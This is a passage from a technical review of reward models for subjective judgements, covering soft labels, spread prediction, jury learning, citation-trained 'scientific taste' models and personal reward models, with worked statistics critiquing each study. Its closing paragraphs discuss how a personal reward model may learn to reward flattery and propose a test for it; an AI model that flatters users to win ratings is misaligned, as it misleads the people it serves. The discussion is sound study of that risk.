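The negative figure doesn't show that exciting AI ideas do worse. With 24 ideas, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.64 to 0.09, and with 19 human ideas it could lie anywhere from −0.27 to 0.60. Noise in the reviews would also weaken the correlation. Suppose the scores of any two reviewers correlate at 0.2, with two reviewers per idea before the experiments and four after. The averages then have reliabilities of 0.33 and 0.50, so even a perfect forecast would show up as a correlation of only

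√(0.33 × 0.50) = 0.41

The study therefore gives good evidence that the excitement scores were too high for the AI ideas, but little evidence about whether such scores can rank ideas within a group. The AI ideas also came from a 2024 model and concerned only prompting, so scores for current models' ideas may not fall by the same amount. The problem for labelling remains, because a reward model trained on the first-round excitement scores would have learned to prefer the AI ideas.

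### Models trained on scientists' judgements

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, in which scientists rated AI hypotheses based on their own work. The researchers contacted the scientists behind 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They extracted the question each preprint set out to answer, and 26 language models proposed hypotheses without seeing the scientists' own. Each scientist rated five of these from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, the probability of being true, and willingness to pursue them. After removing careless answers, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 people.

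None of the questions measured excitement. The closest measure was willingness to pursue a hypothesis, which depended more on how probable the hypothesis seemed than on how novel it was. Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. Highly cited scientists were less willing than others to pursue AI hypotheses, but they didn't rate these hypotheses as less novel, feasible or probable.

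The researchers turned the ratings into comparisons between pairs of hypotheses rated by the same scientist, and trained a 14-billion-parameter reward model on them. They fitted it with the Bradley–Terry formula plus a term for the size of the gap between ratings. The biology version matched the scientist's ranking in 69% of comparisons on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability. The best publicly available reward model they tested, which was trained on general preferences, scored 49% on novelty. A version trained only on novelty scored 41% to 49% on feasibility, so a single model needs labels for each criterion it has to judge.

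#### Why 69% can exceed human agreement

Bao and colleagues compare these figures with agreement between peer reviewers, which they measured at 61.0%. A model can beat this figure without having better judgement than the reviewers.

A model that always gives the majority's answer agrees with a scientist more often than two scientists agree with each other. If scientists split 75–25 on every pair of hypotheses, the model would agree with a randomly chosen scientist 75% of the time, while two randomly chosen scientists would agree only 62.5% of the time.

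The majority might also be wrong. Suppose most scientists mistake unusual wording for a new idea, so that the popular answer is wrong on half the pairs. The model is then right half the time, and so is the average scientist (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25). The model still beats human agreement by 12.5 points, even though it is no better than the scientists at judging novelty. If scientists agreed 61% of the time, the limit derived earlier would allow such a model an accuracy of up to 73%, so it could score 69%.

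The comparison with reviewers is also loose, because the 61% comes from 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences, not from these hypotheses. It measures how often the first-listed reviewers of two papers favoured the same paper as the second-listed reviewers did. The first-listed reviewers of the two papers could be different people, so a strict reviewer on one paper could change the result. The model's task avoided this, since a single scientist ranked both hypotheses in each pair. But the two hypotheses were adjacent in that scientist's ranking of five, which made them harder to separate. A fair benchmark would have other specialists rate the same five hypotheses.

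Bao and colleagues say that the model aligns only moderately with experts. They also warn that it encodes current taste and will need updating as fields change. This matters particularly for novelty, since a new hypothesis may be familiar within a year.

### Citations instead of ratings

Another way to avoid inconsistent ratings is to use citations as labels instead, as Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) did in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. From 2.1 million papers, they formed 720,341 pairs matched by field and date, in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. They trained language models to reason about the titles and abstracts of both papers and pick the more cited one.

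The best model was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. An answer counted only if the model picked the same paper when their order was reversed, so random guessing would score 25%. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model without this training, reached 81.6%. The trained model did about as well on papers published after its training data ended.

That doesn't make it a better judge than the reward model that scored 69%, because its task was easier. Its pairs were chosen to have clear winners, while the reward model had to predict one person's choice between two similar hypotheses. A citation count also combines the decisions of many researchers, which makes it far steadier than one scientist's rating.

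What the model learned from citations also helped it predict other measures. It picked the paper with the higher peer-review score in 88.5% of 611 pairs from ICLR, up from 76.8% before training, and the paper with more online attention in 86.3% of 599 pairs. Citations therefore have something in common with reviewers' judgements. Author fame can't fully explain the model's accuracy, because training still helped when both papers in a pair were linked to the same researcher.

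#### What citations capture and miss

A citation is an action rather than an opinion, and it comes after the research is done. This gives citations an advantage over the excitement scores in the first study by Si and colleagues, because a method that looked exciting but failed is less likely to attract users. Citations are also free to collect, and nobody has to interpret a word like "exciting".

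But researchers cite papers for many reasons. A dull but convenient dataset can be cited thousands of times, while a beautiful result in a small field is cited ten times. Some citations are criticisms, and some only show that a paper was already well known. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as all the citations it can ever be expected to receive, but they can only count those it has received so far. They acknowledge that this undervalues papers whose importance emerges late. It may especially undervalue strange ideas, if other researchers need time to see their use.

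Training a model on citations also leaves out ideas that researchers abandoned before writing a paper, so the data includes few of the failures that lowered the excitement scores of AI ideas. Si and colleagues suggest training models on the results of experiments instead, which would include the failures, but each of their 43 projects took about a hundred hours of work.

Tong and colleagues then used a citation-trained model as a reward model for generating research ideas. Three language models, voting by majority, preferred the larger trained generator's ideas to those of its original version 81.5% of the time. With a reward model that had no citation training, the figure was 73.0%, so citations accounted for a fairly small part of the gain. No person rated these ideas or carried them out. In the earlier experiment, the AI ideas had also looked better than the competing ideas before anyone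 carried them out.

None of these studies measured how closely citations track excitement, so it is unclear whether citations can stand in for it. A developer could test this by asking researchers to score older papers from outside their own specialty for excitement, showing them the results but not the citation counts, and then comparing the scores with the counts. Papers whose scores and counts disagree would be worth reading individually, especially those that excited most readers but were rarely cited.

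## Protocols that keep disagreement in the data

When three of five raters find a story interesting, a majority label records only "interesting". A developer could also keep the 3–2 split, a record of who voted which way, or the quality each rater had in mind. Each gives a reward model information that the majority label omits. Researchers have tested methods that use this information on general preference, toxicity and liking for research ideas, but none of the experiments below asked people how interesting a response was.

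### Soft labels

If 60% of raters prefer response A to response B, a soft label trains the reward model to predict 0.6 instead of 1. The penalty for the pair becomes

−0.6 × ln P − 0.4 × ln(1 − P)

where P is the predicted chance that a rater picks A. The penalty is smallest at P = 0.6, which in the Bradley–Terry model means a score gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. With a majority label, the penalty is just −ln P. It keeps falling as the gap grows, so training pushes the scores apart as if everyone preferred A.

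Soft labels require several raters per pair, and a small panel gives only a rough estimate of the split. With three raters, a pair that divides people 60–40 gets a soft label favouring the less popular response 35% of the time, though these errors average out over many similar pairs. Training on each rater's label separately has the same effect as training on the soft label, because the penalties add up to the same total. Soft labels are therefore an improvement over majority votes, but not over a dataset that keeps every individual label.

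Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained otherwise identical reward models on soft and majority labels from MultiPref, a dataset of general preferences. On PPE-P, a separate test of human preferences, the soft-label model was right 59.3% of the time and the majority-label model 57.1%. The difference was clearer in their predicted probabilities, which had an average squared error of 0.236 with soft labels and 0.295 with majority labels. The majority-label model was so overconfident that its probabilities were less accurate than always predicting 50%, which would give an error of 0.25.

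*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that soft labels reduced the influence of wrong and ambiguous labels but did not help a reward model tell apart responses of similar quality. This is expected, since a label near 0.5 trains the model to give both responses about the same score.

Asking each rater to guess the split is a cheaper way to estimate it. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three raters how many people out of ten would prefer each response. They used these guesses only for testing. For training, they collected ten votes on each pair from a language model, Llama 3 70B, and required a larger gap between the reward model's scores when the votes were closer to unanimous. On 106 test pairs with more than one acceptable answer, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and the raters' guesses rose from 0.57 to 0.63,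 a gain small enough that it could be due to chance. The ten votes also reflect one language model's uncertainty, which may not match the split among people.

#### How a 60–40 split becomes A every time

A reward model can learn the 60–40 split perfectly and still lead to a language model that almost always produces A. If the developer simply selects the response with the highest score, A wins every time, whether the gap is 0.41 or 4. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model changes this less than one might expect. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, showed that the ideal result of training gives each response a probability proportional to

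π_ref × p^(1/β)

where π_ref is the original model's probability for the response, p is the share of raters who prefer it, and β is the weight of the drift penalty. They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' shares to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. The table assumes that the original model was equally likely to write A and B.

| Raters who prefer A | A's share of output, β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
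|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 73% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Raising β to 1 would reproduce the raters' split but would also keep the language model close to its original behaviour, including its faults. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes an extreme case, called preference collapse, in which the original model almost never writes one of the responses. If it writes response A 1% of the time, a 60% preference for A raises A's share only to 1.5%, even with β at 1.

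Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the drift penalty into one part that rewards variety and another that keeps the text likely under the original model. A developer can then increase variety without strengthening the pull towards the original. They tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. When asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor, a model trained in the ordinary way often gave the doctor the same name, while theirs varied the names and family relationships. Quality fell when they increased variety too much, and the best setting was between ordinary training and exactly matching the raters' shares. They suggest that noise in the ratings is one reason. If the 40% who chose B did so by mistake, exaggerating the majority's preference corrects the error.

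Matching the raters' split also means that fewer users get the response they prefer when each sees only one. If 60% of users prefer A and the model always writes A, 60% get the response they prefer. If it writes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, without knowing who is asking, only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% do. Variety helps when people see several responses and can choose. With two responses drawn at random from the same 60/40 split, 76% of users would see the one they prefer at least once.

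### Predicting a spread as well as an average

A soft label describes a pair of responses, so it can't show which of the two divides people. An alternative is to have the reward model predict two numbers for each response: a mean score and a spread, which measures how much scores vary around that mean. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that a rater prefers A is

Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

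where m is the mean, s is the spread and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The study of hidden context by Siththaranjan and colleagues used a model of this kind to look for disagreement.

Comparisons alone can't determine these means and spreads. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every mean and every spread by the same factor leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Ordinary datasets also often contain only one pair per prompt, which leaves one observed share for estimating two means and two spreads. When the means are equal, the formula gives 50% whatever the spreads are, so comparisons can't be used to distinguish a divisive story from one that everybody finds passable.

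The remedy is to also ask raters whether each response is above a low threshold of quality and whether it is above a high one. Fang and colleagues call these thresholds anchors. For example, many raters might judge two stories against anchors of 4 and 7 on a ten-point scale of interest.

| Story | Raters who put it above 4 | Raters who put it above 7 | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental story | 69% | 31% | 5.5 | 3 |
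| Well-made mystery | 93% | 7% | 5.5 | 1 |

On a standard bell curve, 69% and 31% correspond to the positions 0.5 and −0.5. The spread is the distance between the thresholds divided by the distance between these positions, or 3 / 1 = 3. The mean is the lower threshold plus 0.5 spreads, or 4 + 1.5 = 5.5. For the mystery, the positions are 1.5 and −1.5, so the spread is 3 / 3 = 1. Two yes-or-no ratings are enough to show this difference in spread, which no number of comparisons between the two stories would show.

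Fang and colleagues made threshold labels from the scores of an existing reward model or of language models acting as judges, instead of collecting such ratings from people. The table shows how accurately their models, built on Llama 3.2 3B, picked the better response. RewardBench, the other benchmark, mostly tests correctness.

| Reward model | MultiPref training, RewardBench | MultiPref training, PPE-P | HelpSteer3 training, RewardBench | HelpSteer3 training, PPE-P |
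|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score, majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| One score, soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Mean and spread, comparisons only | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and spread, with thresholds labelled by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Threshold labels raised accuracy on RewardBench by four to nine points over the single-score models, but hardly changed it on human preferences. After training on MultiPref, which keeps its raters' disagreements, the model with thresholds did slightly worse on PPE-P than the plain soft-label model. Much of the gain on RewardBench may come from the much stronger model that supplied the threshold labels, and not from modeling the spread of ratings. The comparison doesn't include a single-score model trained on the same extra labels, which would be needed to check this.

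Without the threshold labels, a model trained on HelpSteer2 predicted means and spreads that were strongly correlated. Adding the labels weakened this correlation. But each response had one judge's verdict on each threshold, so the predicted spread may not match how much people disagree.

A developer who has a spread of ratings must still decide how to use it. When choosing among several responses, Fang and colleagues got better results by ranking them on a low point of the predicted distribution, which penalises uncertain responses. A separate single-score reward model evaluated the results, so the test couldn't credit a response for delighting a minority. When the ratings measure interest, the choice of a low or high point can change which response ranks first. The 10th percentile is about 1.7 for the experimental story and 4.2 for the mystery, while the 90th is 9.3 and 6.8. Ranking on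 the 10th percentile therefore picks the mystery and ranking on the 90th picks the experimental story, but neither percentile identifies which readers would love the experimental story.

### Choosing whose judgements count

To predict who will like a response, the reward model needs data on who gave each label. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that predicts how each rater in a dataset would judge a new item. The dataset contains 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five of 17,280 people. Every rater judged at least 20 comments and answered questions about their age, politics and other characteristics.

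The network predicts a rater's score by combining representations of the comment, the rater and the groups the rater belongs to, much as a film service predicts one customer's ratings from those of similar customers. The developer then chooses the make-up of a jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts each one's score and averages the scores. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports the median result. A developer working on science explanations could give eight of twelve seats to people who had never studied the subject, provided the raters had been asked whether they had studied it.

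On comments that were not in the training data, an ordinary model's predictions missed individual raters' scores by 0.90 points on average. Adding the raters' demographic groups to the model reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their individual identities as well reduced it to 0.61. Demographic groups therefore explained fairly little of the differences between raters. Some of the improvement from adding identities may reflect how strict each rater is instead of differences in opinion, because Gordon and colleagues note that a fixed correction for each rater already makes a standard model far more accurate about individuals.

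They then asked 18 online moderators to design juries, and could use 16 of the designs. These juries changed 14% of the system's decisions about which comments were toxic. This result doesn't show whether the new decisions were better, which depends on whose judgement should count.

A jury can contain only the kinds of people who labelled the data. Its output is still an average, although the developer can see any split in the separate predictions.

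### Learning one researcher's taste

A developer can go further and train a reward model for a single person. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings of 2,000 research ideas, five ideas for each of 400 requests. Two PhD researchers each rated every idea from −2 to 2 for how much they liked it overall, not for how exciting it was. Three language models also rated the ideas, on several criteria that included excitement. *TIGER* trained a separate reward model on each rater's labels for 320 requests and tested all five reward models on the other 80. The table shows how often each reward model correctly ordered two ideas that a person had rated differently.

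| Whose ratings trained the reward model | Accuracy for researcher 1 | Accuracy for researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Researcher 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

The model trained on a researcher's own ratings predicted that researcher best, but the model trained on the other researcher's ratings was only 1.9 points worse for researcher 1 and 5.3 points worse for researcher 2. Most of what the models learned was therefore common to both people. Reward models trained on language models' ratings did much worse, but they also received a literature review as input, so that comparison is less direct.

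The gap for researcher 1 may be due to chance. The published margins of error for similar gaps between the AI raters are about three points either way. The test also slightly favours each person's own model, because Gu and colleagues used the same 80 requests to choose which version of each model to keep. Chance and this bias are less likely to explain the 5.3-point gap for researcher 2.

They then used each reward model to train a small language model to write ideas. Researcher 1 preferred the resulting ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, in 19 of 30 pairs, and researcher 2 did so in 17 of 30. Either result could easily be due to chance. It would be more telling to have each researcher choose between ideas from their own model and ideas from the other researcher's. Only the language models made that comparison, and each usually preferred the ideas tailored to it.

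#### Fifteen comparisons instead of 2,000 ratings

Few people would rate 2,000 ideas to get a personal model, since that would take 33 hours at one minute per idea. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to build personal models from only 15 comparisons by each of seven quantum-computing researchers. A language model first scores every proposal on six criteria, such as novelty, depth and generality. A shared formula weights these scores to predict what researchers in general would prefer. The method then adjusts the weights for each person and adds rules for that person's exceptions, keeping a rule only if it improves predictions on comparisons not used in the fitting.

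Each researcher made ten more choices as a test. A prediction counted as correct only if it stayed the same when the two proposals swapped places, and confident choices counted for more.

| Version | Score on real researchers' choices |
|---|---|
| Shared formula only | 0.680 |
| With personal weights | 0.679 |
| With personal weights and rules | 0.693 |

Personalising the formula improved the score by 0.013, or about one choice in 70. The full method beat a language model that only read a researcher's 15 comparisons before predicting (0.479), but nearly all of that advantage came from the shared formula. The method showed more sign of learning with a smaller language model, where the score rose from 0.538 with no personal comparisons to 0.648 after 13, then fell to 0.613 after 15.

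Fan and colleagues also describe two researchers who made opposite choices on the same pairs, so tastes in the group seemed to differ. A live test with 20 researchers from several fields again compared the personalised system with the language model that read each person's history. When people engaged more with one system's chosen proposal than the other's, they favoured the personalised system's choice in 68% of cases. Comparing the system with its own shared formula would have shown how much the personal part contributed.

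### Giving the criterion to the reward model

A developer can let people state what they like instead of inferring it from their choices. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) studied 10,794 votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. They kept creative and everyday requests that did not depend on technical accuracy. Users had picked a winner in 79% of cases, but two other people who reviewed 50 of the pairs found both answers acceptable in over 92% of them.

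To find out what the voters were rewarding, the researchers gave GPT-4o each pair and asked which criteria would favour the first answer and which would favour the second. They then sorted the criteria into two groups by similarity of meaning and checked whether one group mostly favoured the winners. They found almost no match, with a score of 0.001 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For instance, some voters seemed to prefer long, detailed answers, and others short ones.

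The evidence does not support Jia and colleagues' conclusion that people have no unified preferences on subjective requests. The voters never gave their reasons, so GPT-4o guessed their criteria. Sorting these criteria by meaning might also separate those about style from those about content, and would then miss a moderate preference such as 60–40 in favour of detail. Existing reward models, which had no information about the individual voters, still predicted 59% to 69% of the choices, so the voters must have shared some preferences.

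The researchers then trained reward models that read a criterion along with the request and both answers. Their version with 4 billion parameters picked the answer that fitted the criterion about 97% of the time, even when the criterion favoured the answer that the user had rejected. Without a criterion, a model of the same size predicted the users' choices about 63% of the time. The two figures measure different abilities, because GPT-4o had looked at both answers and written each criterion to favour one of them. The 97% result therefore shows that the model can apply a stated preference, but not that a user's stated preference would predict what they choose.

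The accuracy also depended on reading both answers together. On a harder set of tests, the version that did this averaged 95%, while a version that scored each answer separately, as reward models usually do, averaged about 71%.

With this approach, one reward model could serve a user who wants surprising stories and another who wants funny ones. Each label would need to include the quality the rater was judging. "Interesting" would be a poor criterion for a user to enter because it has several meanings, and the model would have no clear indication of which one the user intended. Users may also describe their taste wrongly, just as people sometimes give reasons for choices they never made.

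### The dispute over personal models

Critics of pooling argue that it treats a legitimate minority taste as an error. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) gives a proof that a single reward model can't represent groups with different preferences, and argues that training would follow the majority and ignore the minority. But the earlier result on average win rates shows that pooling sometimes favours a compromise over the majority's first choice. In both cases, the trained model stops producing some people's favourite response.

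In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what is lost when only one answer to a question is chosen as the best. Twenty Malaysians judged whether answers to locally relevant questions were acceptable, with three answers per question and three people per answer. On 79% of the 107 questions, a majority accepted more than one answer. For example, a question about the date of independence can reasonably be answered with 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

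The 79% is weak evidence that the participants held different, coherent views, and their written reasons are better evidence. They accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, an answer would have won a majority 72% of the time, and about 80% of questions would have had at least two answers with a majority.

The argument against personal models is that they may learn noise. Suppose a rater clicks at random on 15 comparisons, and a developer checks whether her choices line up with any of six unrelated qualities, such as humour or length. For any one quality, there is a 12% chance that at least 11 of the 15 choices lean the same way, toward more of it or less. The chance of this happening for at least one of the six is 53%. The developer could then credit her with a taste she doesn't have. Repeating some items first would show that she has no stable preferences.

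Predictions on new items are a second safeguard, because random clicks can't help a model predict later choices. If a rater's own model keeps predicting her choices on new items better than another rater's model does, she must be consistent in some way. That is the best reason to take the 5.3-point gap in *TIGER* seriously. The gap may still reflect a habit, such as favouring longer answers, and it doesn't show how much better a personal model could get. Repeat ratings would show that limit, but Gu and colleagues report none for their two researchers.

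The case for personal models of interest depends mostly on how much of taste is private. The two *TIGER* researchers had similar training and judged the same kind of idea, so they may have had more in common than two readers of fiction would. If the private share of taste in stories is closer to that in abstract art, personal models should help more with stories. The gain might justify the cost for a service with regular users, who supply labels every time they choose what to read. The cost is harder to justify for a developer who pays strangers for labels and will never write for them again. Even so, the developer can easily store an anonymous rater identifier with each label and use it to test for private taste later.

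A model trained to please one person may also learn to flatter them. A user who enjoys being told her theories are brilliant will tend to rate such responses highly, and a personal model has no other raters to offset this. None of the studies above tested for this problem, but *TIGER* does show that a personal score can be a bad target on its own. When the researchers trained a model on GPT-5.6 Terra's estimated taste without their general quality checks, Terra chose the full system's ideas over that model's in 69 of 76 pairs. Removing the taste score and keeping the quality checks did less harm, with the full system winning 51 of 76 pairs.

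A developer could test for flattery by taking drafts with a known mistake and writing two replies to each, one that praises the draft and one that points out the mistake. If the author's personal reward model scores the praise higher more often than a pooled model does, the personal model has learned to reward flattery.
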